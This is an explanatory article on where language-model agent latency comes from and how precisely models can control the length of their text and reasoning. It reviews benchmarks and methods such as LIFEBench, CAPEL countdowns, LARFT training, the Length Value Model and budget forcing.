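# How language-model agents can deliberately change their own response latency

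## Where response latency comes from and what an agent controls

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, searching the web and sending messages. Response latency is the real time between the agent receiving an input and its answer or action taking effect. People who build agents mostly see latency as something to reduce, but an agent can also change its own latency. For example, it finishes later if it writes a longer answer, reasons for longer before answering, or calls a tool that only waits. How well an agent could deliberately time its actions depends on which parts of the delay it can control and how much the rest varies.

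### Tokens, tool calls and turns

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word. A model handles a request in two phases. It first reads the prompt, which can include instructions, the conversation so far, and the contents of files. The hardware can process the prompt's tokens in parallel because they are all available from the start. The model then writes its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it. As a result, a thousand tokens of output usually take far longer than a thousand tokens of prompt. Engineers describe the reading phase by the time to first token and the writing phase by decode speed, the number of tokens the model writes per second.

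Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer, and the products built on them usually hide or condense that text, so much of what the model writes never reaches the user. Hidden tokens take as long to generate as visible ones. *Claude Opus 5*, a July 2026 profile of the Anthropic model by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, reports a wait of 2.76 seconds for the first token of the visible answer at the lowest of five effort settings and 22.92 seconds at the highest. The model's speed hardly changed between settings (72 to 78 tokens per second), so nearly all of the extra 20 seconds went into additional reasoning, roughly 1,500 tokens.

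A model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent through a harness, the software around the model that runs its tool calls and feeds back the results; Claude Code and Codex are two harnesses for programming work. A tool call is a stretch of output in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs, for instance a command to run in a terminal. The harness runs the command, adds the result to the prompt and has the model continue from there. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) describes the Codex harness as a loop of this kind, and OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* gives the stopping rule: the loop repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. OpenAI calls everything from the user's input to that message one turn. A single turn, OpenAI notes, can hold hundreds of tool calls. (Other writers count each pass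 through the loop as a turn, which makes turn counts hard to compare. "Model call" is a safer name for a single pass.)

### The latency sum

The latency of a turn is a sum over its model calls:

> latency = sum over model calls of [ queueing and network time + time to read the prompt + (reasoning tokens + visible tokens) ÷ decode speed + tool running time + explicit waiting ]

The time for a job that runs over several turns adds up the same way, plus whatever time the user takes between turns. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a shorter formula that covers only writing time. It multiplies the number of tokens by the seconds per token, and assumes that the seconds per token stay roughly constant. This should work fairly well for a chat reply from one deployment, but for an agent it leaves out the time between stretches of writing.

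When a harness runs several tools at once, the full sum should include only the slowest of them. An action takes effect when its tool runs, possibly long before the final message, so its timing depends only on the terms up to that point.

Control over these terms is split among the provider, the developer and the agent. The provider runs the model on its machines and sells access to it. The developer builds the agent and chooses its model, harness and settings. The agent works within the limits set by the other two.

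| Part of the sum | Who sets it | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing and network time | Provider, other users' traffic, the network | Incur it more or fewer times, by making more or fewer model calls |
| Time to read the prompt | Provider (hardware, reuse of earlier work); developer (instructions, tool descriptions) | Bring more or less material into the prompt, for example by opening files |
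| Reasoning and visible tokens | Agent, within the developer's effort setting and caps | Write more or less |
| Decode speed | Provider; developer, by choosing the model, provider and speed mode | Nothing directly |
| Tool running time | Developer (which tools exist, time limits); the machine the tool runs on | Choose the tool and its inputs |
| Explicit waiting | Agent, if the developer has given it a means of waiting | Choose when and how long to wait, up to the harness's limits |
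| Number of model calls | Agent, within the developer's limits | Split work into more or fewer steps, check again, retry |

An agent can change its latency most by changing how many tokens it writes, within limits the developer sets. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five effort settings, from low to max, and a limit of 128,000 output tokens. Artificial Analysis measured 2.46 seconds to the first answer token at low effort, and its *GPT-6 Astra (Max) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* reports 214.40 seconds at max. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* shows that average time per benchmark task roughly doubles between the top two settings, from 9.4 to 19.2 minutes, while speed barely changes, from 47 to 45 tokens per second. Effort therefore changes how much the model writes, with little effect on how fast it writes. At the 45 to 54 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis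 has measured at max effort, writing 128,000 tokens would take about 40 to 47 minutes. This limits how long the agent can extend one model call by writing, though it can always make another call.

Each additional call adds latency because it goes through the queue and the network again, and the model has to read the prompt again, which grows with the conversation. To reduce this delay, providers store the results of recent reading, so the model can skip the opening text of a new prompt if it matches one their servers have just processed. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* reports that this can cut the time to first token by up to 80%. The reuse only applies to recently processed prompts, so if an agent pauses for long enough, its next read may be slower than the last, adding to the delay from the pause itself.

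OpenAI's and Anthropic's advice to developers closely follows the sum. The first three principles in OpenAI's *Latency optimization* are to process tokens faster, generate fewer of them and use fewer input tokens. Anthropic also advises keeping the prompt and the output short. An agent could slow its responses by generating more tokens and using more input tokens, but it can't control how fast the tokens are processed.

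The harness adds latency that the model neither generates nor requests. When OpenAI launched Astra, it also updated the Codex harness to speed up computer use. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that together they finished tasks on a web-browsing benchmark 1.9 times as fast as the previous model's setup. OpenAI doesn't separate the two effects, so the harness's share could be small. Client software can also wait without the model's involvement. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, when a request hits that service's rate limit, Anthropic's software library by default retries up to twice, waiting before each retry for as long as the server specifies. From outside, such a pause could look just like one the agent chose, but it counts as queueing in the latency sum.

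### Why the same text takes different times

Decode speed is the term that varies most for reasons outside the agent's control. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which writing 200 tokens of code might take 4 seconds on an A100 (a data-centre graphics chip, or GPU), 8 seconds through a provider's online interface, including network delay, and 20 seconds on a consumer GPU running a compressed copy of the model. Those times work out to 50, 25 and 10 tokens per second from start to finish. Nothing in the prompt indicates which deployment the model is running on, which partly explains why models estimate their own speed so badly.

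Measured differences are larger than that. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download it and run it, so many providers sell access to the same one. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 15 of them by the average time the model takes per benchmark task, and the range runs from 0.9 minutes at Cerebras to 86 minutes at DeepInfra. DeepInfra is an outlier. Without it the slowest is Together AI at 16.6 minutes, which is still about 18 times as long as Cerebras. (Artificial Analysis now divides output tokens by the whole request time, including the wait for the first token, so its speeds mix a little queueing and reading in with the writing.)

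Hardware accounts for a good part of the spread. The three fastest providers in that comparison, Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq, all design their own chips. Software also matters. The vLLM project, which makes an open-source program for serving models, describes a deployment of DeepSeek V3.2 that reached 230 tokens per second for a single user, more than four times what most providers report for that model.

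**Batching.** A GPU rarely works for one user at a time. To produce a token it has to fetch the model's parameters from memory, which is slow, and it can use one fetch to produce the next token for many users' requests at once. Providers therefore group requests into batches. A bigger batch gets more total work out of the chip, and each user's text arrives more slowly. SemiAnalysis' *Running gpt-oss-120b on MI355X* measured this trade-off on an AMD chip, using the same model as above and a chat workload of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out:

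| Speed for each user (tokens/s) | Total throughput per GPU (tokens/s) | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38,497 | $0.011 |
| 100 | 23,792 | $0.018 |
| 150 | 14,133 | $0.029 |
| 200 | 8,871 | $0.047 |

Serving each user four times as fast costs slightly more than four times as much per token, so providers have a reason not to run everyone at full speed. The speed they choose can change with demand, which means an agent's speed depends partly on how many other users share the same machines.

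**Speed modes.** The same trade-off lets providers charge more for faster output. Anthropic's fast mode, which the developer turns on in the request, runs the same model at a higher price and produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. Anthropic says the gain is in output speed, not time to first token, so fast mode mainly raises the decode speed and leaves the other terms in the sum about the same. The English documentation lists it for Claude Opus 5.5 and, as a preview, two older models. The Chinese edition of the same page, *快速模式*, adds Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

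OpenAI has a service with the same name and advertised gain, which developers can turn on for one request or a whole project, but they do not fully control the result. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode*, the system may drop some requests back to standard speed if a customer's traffic climbs too quickly. The recommended limit is 50% growth every 15 minutes once traffic reaches a million input tokens per minute. The response is labeled with the tier that processed it, so the developer's software can check afterwards, but the model cannot use the label while it is still writing. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also promises a more consistent speed than the standard service "even during peak demand", which suggests that standard requests slow down when many people are using them.

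A newer tier, Ultrafast mode, has the widest gap between two speeds of one model. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced in August that GPT-5.6 Sol would run on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times the standard speed. Only selected customers had access at first. OpenAI has since opened an Ultrafast mode to all GPT-6 Astra users, according to its developer guide, *GPT-6 Astra*.

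Speculative decoding makes speed depend on the text being generated, whereas batching and speed modes affect a request regardless of its text. A small, fast draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass, which takes little longer than generating one token. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. In the standard form of the method, this doesn't change the output's quality because the large model checks every guessed token.

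How much time this saves depends on how often the large model accepts the draft model's guesses. Suppose the draft model guesses four tokens at a time, and each guess has a probability *a* of passing the check, independently of the others. One pass of the large model then yields an average of 1 + *a* + *a*² + *a*³ + *a*⁴ tokens. That is about 4.1 tokens per pass for predictable text with *a* = 0.9, and about 1.9 for hard-to-guess text with *a* = 0.5. Ignoring drafting time, the model generates the predictable text roughly twice as fast as the hard-to-guess text. Boilerplate code and passages copied from the prompt tend to be predictable, while unusual phrasing tends to be hard to guess.

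DeepSeek offers an optional speculative decoding module with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which increases the model from 1.6 to 1.7 trillion parameters, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*. Whoever serves the model decides whether to run the module. The agent cannot set the decode speed, but under speculative decoding, what it writes has some effect on that speed. Dividing the number of tokens by one fixed speed therefore gives only an approximate generation time, even on a single deployment.

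### A worked example

Suppose an agent reasons for 2,000 tokens and then writes a 400-token answer, running on GPT-5.6 Sol at either of the two speeds OpenAI advertises. Ultrafast gives 750 tokens per second, and the implied standard speed is a fourteenth of that, or about 54. Both are best-case figures. This example also assumes that queueing, the network and reading the prompt together add one second to each model call.

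| | Standard (about 54 tokens/s) | Ultrafast (750 tokens/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing, network and reading | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| 2,000 reasoning tokens | 37.3 s | 2.7 s |
| 400 visible tokens | 7.5 s | 0.5 s |
| **Total** | **45.8 s** | **4.2 s** |
| Total with a 30-second wait | 76.8 s | 35.2 s |

The last row adds 31 seconds to each total because a wait is a tool call. The model writes the call (a few dozen tokens, not counted here), the harness waits 30 seconds, and then it calls the model again, which adds another second of overhead.

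The same text takes about eleven times as long on the standard service as on Ultrafast without the wait, but just over twice as long with it, because the wait makes up most of the Ultrafast total and does not depend on decode speed. Without the wait, two extra seconds in a queue would lengthen the Ultrafast total by nearly half and the standard total by about 4%, which hardly anyone would notice.

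An agent that wants a 30-second delay but has no way to wait has to fill the time by writing. That takes about 1,600 extra tokens on the standard service and 22,500 on Ultrafast. If the agent assumed standard speed and wrote 1,600 tokens while running on Ultrafast, it would delay its answer by only about two seconds.

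## How precisely models control the length of their text

To fill a chosen delay by writing, an agent needs length control, the ability to write text of a chosen length. People often ask for a certain length (a 100-word summary, a 2,000-word report), so researchers have tested length control thoroughly, mostly by stating a length in the prompt and measuring the output. Nearly all of these tests count words, but writing time depends on the number of tokens, and models are much worse at hitting a token target than a word target.

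### Measures and kinds of instruction

Researchers mostly use three measures. Exact match is the share of answers that have precisely the requested length. Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, in words or tokens, whatever its direction. Length deviation expresses the miss as a share of the request:

> length deviation = (actual length − requested length) ÷ requested length

If a model answers three requests for 500 words with 450, 500 and 600 words, its exact match rate is one in three, its mean absolute error is 50 words, and its length deviations are −10%, 0 and +20%. Averaging the signed deviations gives about +3%, which understates the error because the short and long answers partly cancel out. Researchers therefore usually average the absolute values, which gives 10%. The deviations below are absolute values unless they carry a sign.

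It also matters whether the prompt asks for exactly 500 words, at most 500 or at least 500. Only "exactly" tests precision, because a single sentence satisfies "at most 500" and a model can satisfy "at least 500" by rambling. For timing, the three would correspond to finishing at a set moment, finishing before a deadline and waiting for a minimum period. A good score on "at most" or "at least" prompts is therefore weak evidence that an agent could finish at a particular time.

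### Where models stood in 2025

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on all three kinds of instruction. It combined 360 tasks in English and Chinese (answering questions, summarizing, reasoning and creative writing) with each of the three instructions and ten target lengths, for a total of 10,800 instances. The target lengths doubled from 16 to 8,192 words, or characters for Chinese.

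LIFEBench converts each deviation into a score from 0 to 100. Under "exactly", an answer 10% too long gets 82 and one 10% too short gets 61. The benchmark penalizes short answers more because a user can delete excess text. On this scale, 23 of the 26 models averaged below 60. The best was o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, with 75.4 and a mean deviation of 13%. Models found the looser instructions much easier, with 19 scoring above 90 on "at most" and 6 on "at least".

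Models generally scored lower on longer targets. Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 70 for targets up to 128 words, but its score fell from 81 at 256 words to 37 at 2,048. No model consistently scored above 40 on targets of 4,096 words or more. At 8,192 words, on average more than a tenth of answers used what Zhang, Zhou and colleagues call lazy strategies, such as stopping early or declining to write so much. In a separate test that asked for at least 32,768 words, or about as much as the model's output limit allowed, only seven models met the target even in the longest tenth of their answers. A model's published output limit was therefore a poor guide to how much it would write.

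Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted an answer in its reasoning, counted the words, and revised the draft if the count was wrong. This helped somewhat with short targets and failed with long ones. Reasoning did not help every model. The reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash deviated from the target length by 53%, compared with 36% for the ordinary version. Drafting and counting also use tokens, so accurate visible length doesn't imply accurate timing. A visible answer of exactly 16 words might follow several hundred tokens of hidden reasoning.

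### Why models lose count

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network with no built-in word counter. A transformer computes each new token using a fixed number of layers, which draw on the earlier text through attention, a weighted average over earlier tokens. An average over ten similar items can look much like an average over a hundred, so attention is a poor way to count. The network also gets information about each token's position in the sequence, which gives it some idea of how far along it is. But these positions are counted in tokens, and a word can take one token or several.

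Xie and Lee (2025), in *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs*, gave 11 models sentences of one to ten words and asked for the count, without examples or any instruction to reason step by step. The models were right at least 95% of the time for one or two words, and on average less than 20% of the time for ten. (The question asked how many "tokens" the sentence had while the scoring counted words, so some of these errors may be misunderstandings.)

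Models also misjudge the length of their own writing. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small open models write 1,000 summaries with targets between 100 and 400 tokens, then asked each model how long its own summaries were. The errors grew with length in all three models. More accurate estimates also tended to go with better length control. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, estimated word counts much more accurately than token counts. When summarizing government reports, it missed word targets by 33 words on average and token targets by 109 tokens.

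LIFEBench includes a similar test, in which the model adds a word count to the end of its answer. Models tended to overshoot short targets and undershoot long ones, and in both cases to report a count that was wrong in the direction of the target. One model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, reported the requested number even when its answer had a different length. A model's own word count is therefore weak evidence of how much it has written.

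Transformers can hold accurate information about a count and still fail to output it. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) tested models of 0.4 to 8 billion parameters on counting tasks and found that the right count could be read almost perfectly from their internal activity. The final layer, which turns that activity into a choice of token, barely picked up this information. Changing only the nine rows of that layer that produce digits raised accuracy from at most 50% to between 61% and 100%, depending on the task.

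Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, found related signals while models were writing. They could estimate an answer's length from the model's internal state at the last token, as early as the second layer. At the first token, they could partly predict the coming length from about the tenth layer on. So the model has some information about length, including a rough plan, but it lacks a reliable running total that it can use to stop at the right word.

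### Newer models

Exact lengths were still hard for models in 2026, even very short ones. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked 13 models to answer simple questions in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 82% of the time and GPT-5.5, with reasoning turned off, 63%. The average was about 50% across the 11 models in the main analysis, which excluded two Gemini models that gave abnormally short outputs, possibly because of a fault in the test software. Errors were small, averaging 0.7 words. When Zhan and colleagues accepted anything from 8 to 12 words, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded every time, compared with 58% for exact counts.

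Success rates depended heavily on how the request was phrased. In a second round, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 81% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words" but only 24% with "Use no word count except N". Moving the number to the end of an ordinary positive sentence lowered the average success rate across nine models from 55% to 37%. A success rate from one prompt can therefore be a misleading measure of a model's precision.

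At lengths of several thousand words the misses become large. *StoryScope* (2026) had five models write over 10,000 stories each, with a request for "approximately N words" and a median target of 5,000:

| Model | Mean difference from target (words) | Mean deviation | Within 10% of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +575 | 16.6% | 38.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −2,968 | 35.2% | 15.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −3,089 | 36.9% | 19.4% |
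| DeepSeek V3.2 | −3,296 | 39.9% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | +409 | 40.2% | 9.6% |

GPT-5.4's stories were only 409 words too long on average, the smallest difference in the table, but its mean deviation was the largest. Some of its stories ran far over the target and others far under, so the errors largely cancelled out in the average. Kimi, Gemini and DeepSeek averaged about 3,000 words each, although the average target was over 6,000. Their errors are fairly consistent, so a user could partly correct for them by asking for more words than they want.

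*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models of late 2026 keep to an upper limit. It had them write military planning briefs from packets of ten to twelve documents, with a limit of 3,000 words stated in the prompt. GPT-6 Astra never went over, but Claude Opus 5 did in 27 of 30 briefs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in all 30, even though the benchmark enforced the limit before grading. It's hard to tell whether Opus and Gemini misjudged their length or gave the limit low priority, since the task rewards covering many points. Upper limits were the easy case in LIFEBench, but these results show that they can't be assumed to be easy when a model has a lot to include.

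### Counting in the open

If a model can't keep a total internally, it can write the total down. Xie and Lee turned this into a prompt that they call CAPEL, short for Countdown-Aided Prompting for Exact Length. The user adds a set of rules to an ordinary request:

1. Write a marker containing the target number, followed by exactly one word. Punctuation attached to the word is fine.
2. Write a marker with the next lower number and one more word. Continue like this, without skipping or repeating a number and without putting two markers in a row.
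3. After the word that goes with marker 1, write marker 0 and stop.

Their example for five words is:

`<5>Hello, <4>world! <3>How's <2>everything? <1>Great. <0>`

Software then removes the markers and leaves the five words. At each step, the model only has to look at the last marker and subtract one. Xie and Lee chose steps of one because a countdown in tens would make the model count the nine words between markers, which it does badly.

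In one test of the CAPEL prompt, models had to write passages of an exact length, from 1 to 1,000 words, on any topic. GPT-4.1 hit the exact length 1.9% of the time with a plain request and 94.2% with CAPEL, and its mean deviation fell from 24% to about 0.02%. DeepSeek-V3 went from 0.7% to 86.8% exact matches. The reasoning model o4-mini was an exception. It did well with the plain request, with 41.6% exact matches and a mean deviation of 4%. CAPEL raised its exact matches to 51.2% but also raised its mean deviation to 48%, because the model sometimes refused or stopped after a few markers. On LIFEBench's "exactly" tasks, with targets of up to 8,192 words, CAPEL raised GPT-4.1's exact matches from 4.5% to 39%.

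The countdown reduces answer quality. On a set of general chat questions with length targets, CAPEL raised GPT-4.1's exact matches from 9.7% to 74.9%, but another model's rating of the answers fell from 4.84 to 4.06. The paper's abstract gives a figure above 95% for this test, which the results table doesn't support. Planning good sentences is presumably harder when a number interrupts every word. Xie and Lee avoided the loss in quality and kept most of the gain in exact matches by having the model write a free draft and then rewrite it with the countdown in the same response. That version scored 66.9% on exact matches and 5.33 on quality.

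Both versions make the response slower because the model has to generate the markers as tokens. If a marker takes about three tokens, a 500-word passage of roughly 670 tokens needs another 1,500 for its markers, which more than triples the writing time. Drafting first adds the draft's tokens as well. The final text is very close to the requested length, but an estimate of the delay based on that text alone would be far too low.

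### Feedback from an external counter

Xiao and colleagues give models a running count of their output, a method they call dynamic length feedback. Their software pauses the model at the end of each sentence, counts the output so far, inserts a short note such as "used_tokens=137" into the text, and lets the model continue. The prompt explains what the notes mean, and the method needs no training.

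With Qwen3-8B summarizing government reports, the share of summaries within 10 tokens of the target rose from 15% to 58%. For targets given as a number of sentences, exact matches rose from 36% to 79%. Quality ratings dropped only slightly. Smaller models benefited less reliably. On the same task, Qwen3-4B's share within 10 tokens rose from 12% to 21%, but its mean error grew from 58 to 61 tokens.

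Feedback helps because the model only has to judge how much text remains after each note, so errors don't accumulate over the whole text. An agent with a terminal can get cruder feedback by saving a draft to a file and running a word-count command, but it learns the length only after writing the draft, and each check requires another model call.

### Training models to count

LARFT, a training method from Zhang, Du and colleagues, tries to fix the weakness in the model itself by combining two exercises. In the first, the model writes several answers to a request with a length target. Each answer earns a reward of one minus its length deviation, or zero if the deviation is above 100%, and training makes the higher-reward answers in each group more likely. In the second, the model sees a text it has just written and learns to state how many words it contains. The counting exercise has the most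 weight early in training and fades out towards the end.

The table gives mean deviations on LIFEBench, leaving out targets that were too long for these models:

| Model | Before training | Length reward only | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39% | 31% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 17% | 11% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45% | 22% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41% | 20% | 13% |

A 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 was thus slightly more accurate than o3-mini, though it was tested on a somewhat easier range of lengths. Other abilities mostly held up, with an average loss of 1.45 points on four general tests. The loss was uneven, and Llama-3.1-8B fell by 8 points on a test of school mathematics.

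Zhang, Du and colleagues also trained models on the counting exercise alone, which had almost no effect on length control. Llama-3.2-3B's LIFEBench score went from 40.9 to 40.7 and Qwen2.5-3B's from 46.0 to 46.8. Xiao and colleagues found a link between estimating length and controlling it, but these results suggest that poor estimation isn't the whole problem. When Zhang, Du and colleagues then added the length reward, the models that had learned to count gained about 4 points more than models trained with the reward alone. Knowing the length of a text seems to help only once a model has also learned to act on it while writing.

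### Words and tokens

An agent that wanted to control its writing time would need to control tokens. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Length Value Model*, adapted LIFEBench to measure this. They kept its 360 tasks but stated the targets in tokens, from 32 to 1,024, with instructions such as "Your answer must be equal to 512 tokens." The closed models of early 2026 did badly:

| Model | Mean deviation, "equal to" | Score, "equal to" | Score, "at most" |
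|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 35.5 | 51.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reasoning | 87% | 53.2 | 67.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 49.3 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 105% | 34.1 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 123% | 40.3 | 57.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning | 124% | 51.3 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning | 131% | 47.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 135% | 37.4 | 65.4 |

An empty answer would have a deviation of 100%, so a model can only average more than that by writing far too much. All of these models scored 98.9 or higher on "at least" and none scored above 73 on "at most", which also suggests that they tend to write too much.

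Length errors varied widely around the averages. If every answer from Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had run over by 87%, its "equal to" score would have been about 18. It scored 53.2, so many of its answers must have been fairly close to the requested length while others were several times too long.

Part of the excess could come from how Zhang, Yang and colleagues counted tokens. They used either the model's own tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) or the count returned by the provider. That count can include hidden reasoning, which would inflate the results for reasoning models. This can't be the main explanation, though, because GPT-5.4 did about equally badly with and without reasoning.

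GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B were tested with both word and token targets, which allows a rough comparison. GPT-4o deviated by 31% on the original LIFEBench, which uses word targets, and by 74% on the token version. Qwen2.5-7B deviated by 36% and 71%. Deviations were larger on the token version even though it omits targets above 1,024, on which models did worst in the original.

The reason token counts are so much harder to hit than word counts isn't settled. One likely explanation is that people often write about word counts but rarely about token counts, so models have seen few examples. Tokenizers also differ, so the same paragraph can have different token counts in two models. An agent aiming for 1,600 tokens of English prose might do better to target about 1,200 words, using the common rule of thumb of three words to four tokens. That conversion is unreliable for code, numbers and many languages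 other than English.

### Steering towards a token count

The Length Value Model itself is a second, smaller model that Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained to estimate how many tokens an answer still has to go. It makes a new estimate at every token. Remaining lengths vary from a handful of tokens to tens of thousands, which makes the raw number awkward to learn, so the model predicts a compressed version of it:

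> value = −(1 − γ^(remaining tokens))

Here γ is a constant just below 1, so the value lies between −1 and 0 and rises towards 0 as the end approaches. With γ = 0.997, which the researchers used for the Qwen2.5 models, the value is −0.03 with 10 tokens remaining, −0.26 with 100 and −0.95 with 1,000. Training needs no human labels, because any finished answer shows how many tokens remained at each point.

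To reach a target length, the software takes the 15 most likely next tokens at each step and uses the value model to predict how much text would follow each one. It then picks the token whose predicted remainder is closest to the number of tokens left to reach the target. Words like "wait" and "try" tend to precede longer continuations, and "therefore" shorter ones.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared this with other methods on Qwen2.5-7B, with token targets throughout:

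| Method | Model calls | Mean deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 71% |
| CAPEL countdown, adapted to tokens | 1 | 141% |
| Length Value Model | 1 | 44% |
| Best of eight separate answers | 8 | 29% |
| Dynamic length feedback | up to 8 | 16% |
| Repeated revision, with the error reported each time | 8 | 14% |
| Repeated revision plus Length Value Model | 8 | 6% |

CAPEL was nearly perfect at controlling word counts with GPT-4.1, but here it did worse than a plain request. This may be partly because Qwen2.5-7B is a much weaker model. A countdown also depends on the model writing exactly one unit after each marker. If the model writes a whole word each time, it will overshoot a token target whenever a word has more than one token.

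The most accurate methods in the table are less useful for timing than they look. Choosing the best of eight answers means writing all eight, and repeated revision means writing the text again and again. The deviation covers only the version that survives, while the delay includes every discarded one. Dynamic feedback and the Length Value Model keep what they write, so their token counts say more about the time taken. Even they add some delay. Each pause for feedback in this comparison started a new model call, and steering with the value model made generation 1.9 times as slow, after the researchers had the software skip it wherever the next token was nearly certain. (Without that shortcut, generation took 4.55 times as long.)

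The value model can also forecast lengths without controlling them. From the prompt alone, its largest version predicted the typical length of an answer with an average error of 10% for mathematics, 15% for code and 17% for general instructions. Individual answers are harder to predict because the same prompt can produce answers of very different lengths. For single answers to mathematics problems, a smaller version was off by 27% before the first token and by 15% on average at points during generation. A developer could use such forecasts to estimate roughly how long a response will take. An agent on a commercial service has no access to such a model unless the developer or provider supplies one, so it must rely on its own much poorer estimate when it aims for a number of tokens.

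## How precisely models control the length of their reasoning

A reasoning model often writes far more before its answer than in it, so the length of its reasoning strongly affects response latency. The model controls that length when it follows a budget in the prompt, such as "think for 2,000 tokens", usually after special training. It also controls the length when it has no budget and reasons longer on some requests than on others, for instance when a problem is hard. Software can cut the reasoning off, and a developer can choose a setting that makes it longer, but neither is control by the model. It is easy to overestimate the model's control, because an outside limit can produce very precise lengths even if the model has no sense of length.

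### Budget forcing

The best-known outside limit is budget forcing, which Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced as a simple way to vary how long a model reasons. They turned a 32-billion-parameter chat model into a reasoning model by training it on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. Like other reasoning models, s1-32B writes a special marker when it finishes reasoning, and then writes its answer. Budget forcing interferes with that marker in one of two ways:

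- To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts the marker itself once the model reaches a token limit, sometimes followed by the words "Final Answer:". The model then answers with whatever it has worked out so far.
- To prolong the reasoning, the software blocks the marker when the model tries to write it, and usually adds the word "Wait" instead. The model continues from there as though it had written "Wait" itself, often by checking its work.

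In one example, s1-32B counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After the software added "Wait", the model went back over the word and found three.

Prolonging the reasoning raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, from 50% to 57%, or two more problems solved. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into a repetitive loop. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that s1's accuracy rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. It attributes most or all of the link between length and accuracy in this method to cutting reasoning short rather than prolonging it. "Wait" is also an imprecise way to add time, because the number of tokens it adds depends on when the model next tries to stop.

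Muennighoff and colleagues also compared budget forcing with simply telling the model how long to reason. They measured control as a share of test runs:

> control = runs whose reasoning length stays within the set range ÷ all runs

The range usually had only an upper end, so the scores mostly measure how often the model stayed under a limit, not how well it hit a target. Budget forcing scored 100% because the software enforces the limit. A token limit in the prompt scored 40%, and a limit on the number of reasoning steps (of about 100 tokens each) scored 60%. When allowed fewer steps, the model wrote longer ones, so the total length barely changed. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that their model can't reliably count tokens, even with training. That may be too strong, since each score comes from only five runs and later training methods did much better.

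Software can also enforce a limit more gradually. The method in *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) counts the reasoning tokens and makes the closing marker more likely at about 95% of the budget. If the model is still reasoning at the limit, the software forces the marker. From outside, many responses would seem to end just before the limit without being cut off, although the software does the counting.

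### A cap on reasoning is not a cap on the response

Cutting reasoning short doesn't always make the response much shorter. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, applied budget forcing to small models that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. With reasoning capped at 500 tokens, responses to mathematics problems often still ran to about 2,000 tokens or more. They were longer than with a cap of 1,000. The models hadn't finished solving the problem when the software closed the reasoning, so they continued in the answer.

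At 50 tokens per second, 500 tokens of reasoning take 10 seconds, but a 2,000-token response takes 40. A user would see the answer begin promptly and then continue for half a minute. Measuring control over latency therefore requires counting the whole response.

The same models sometimes failed to stop. In one response, a model wrote "wait" 577 times and repeated one paragraph 180 times before it reached its length limit. Zhang, Huang and colleagues examined the most likely next tokens at the end of each repeated block. In 87.5% of cases, the token that ends the response was among the top five, but the model didn't pick it. Making that token more likely cut response length by up to half without reducing accuracy. A very long response can therefore come from a failure to stop rather than a decision to reason for longer.

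### Effort settings

Developers mostly adjust how much today's frontier models reason by choosing an effort setting, which the model can't change unless the harness lets it. At the speeds Artificial Analysis measured, the extra wait at max effort compared with low effort on GPT-6 Astra corresponds to roughly 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

An effort setting lets the developer shift the typical length of a model's reasoning up or down but, unlike a token budget, doesn't specify a length. The model determines the length of each response. At max effort, Astra's average time per benchmark task was more than five times its wait for the first answer token in Artificial Analysis' speed test. This suggests that reasoning length still depends heavily on the task, although the figures aren't strictly comparable because some of the benchmark tasks may need several model calls.

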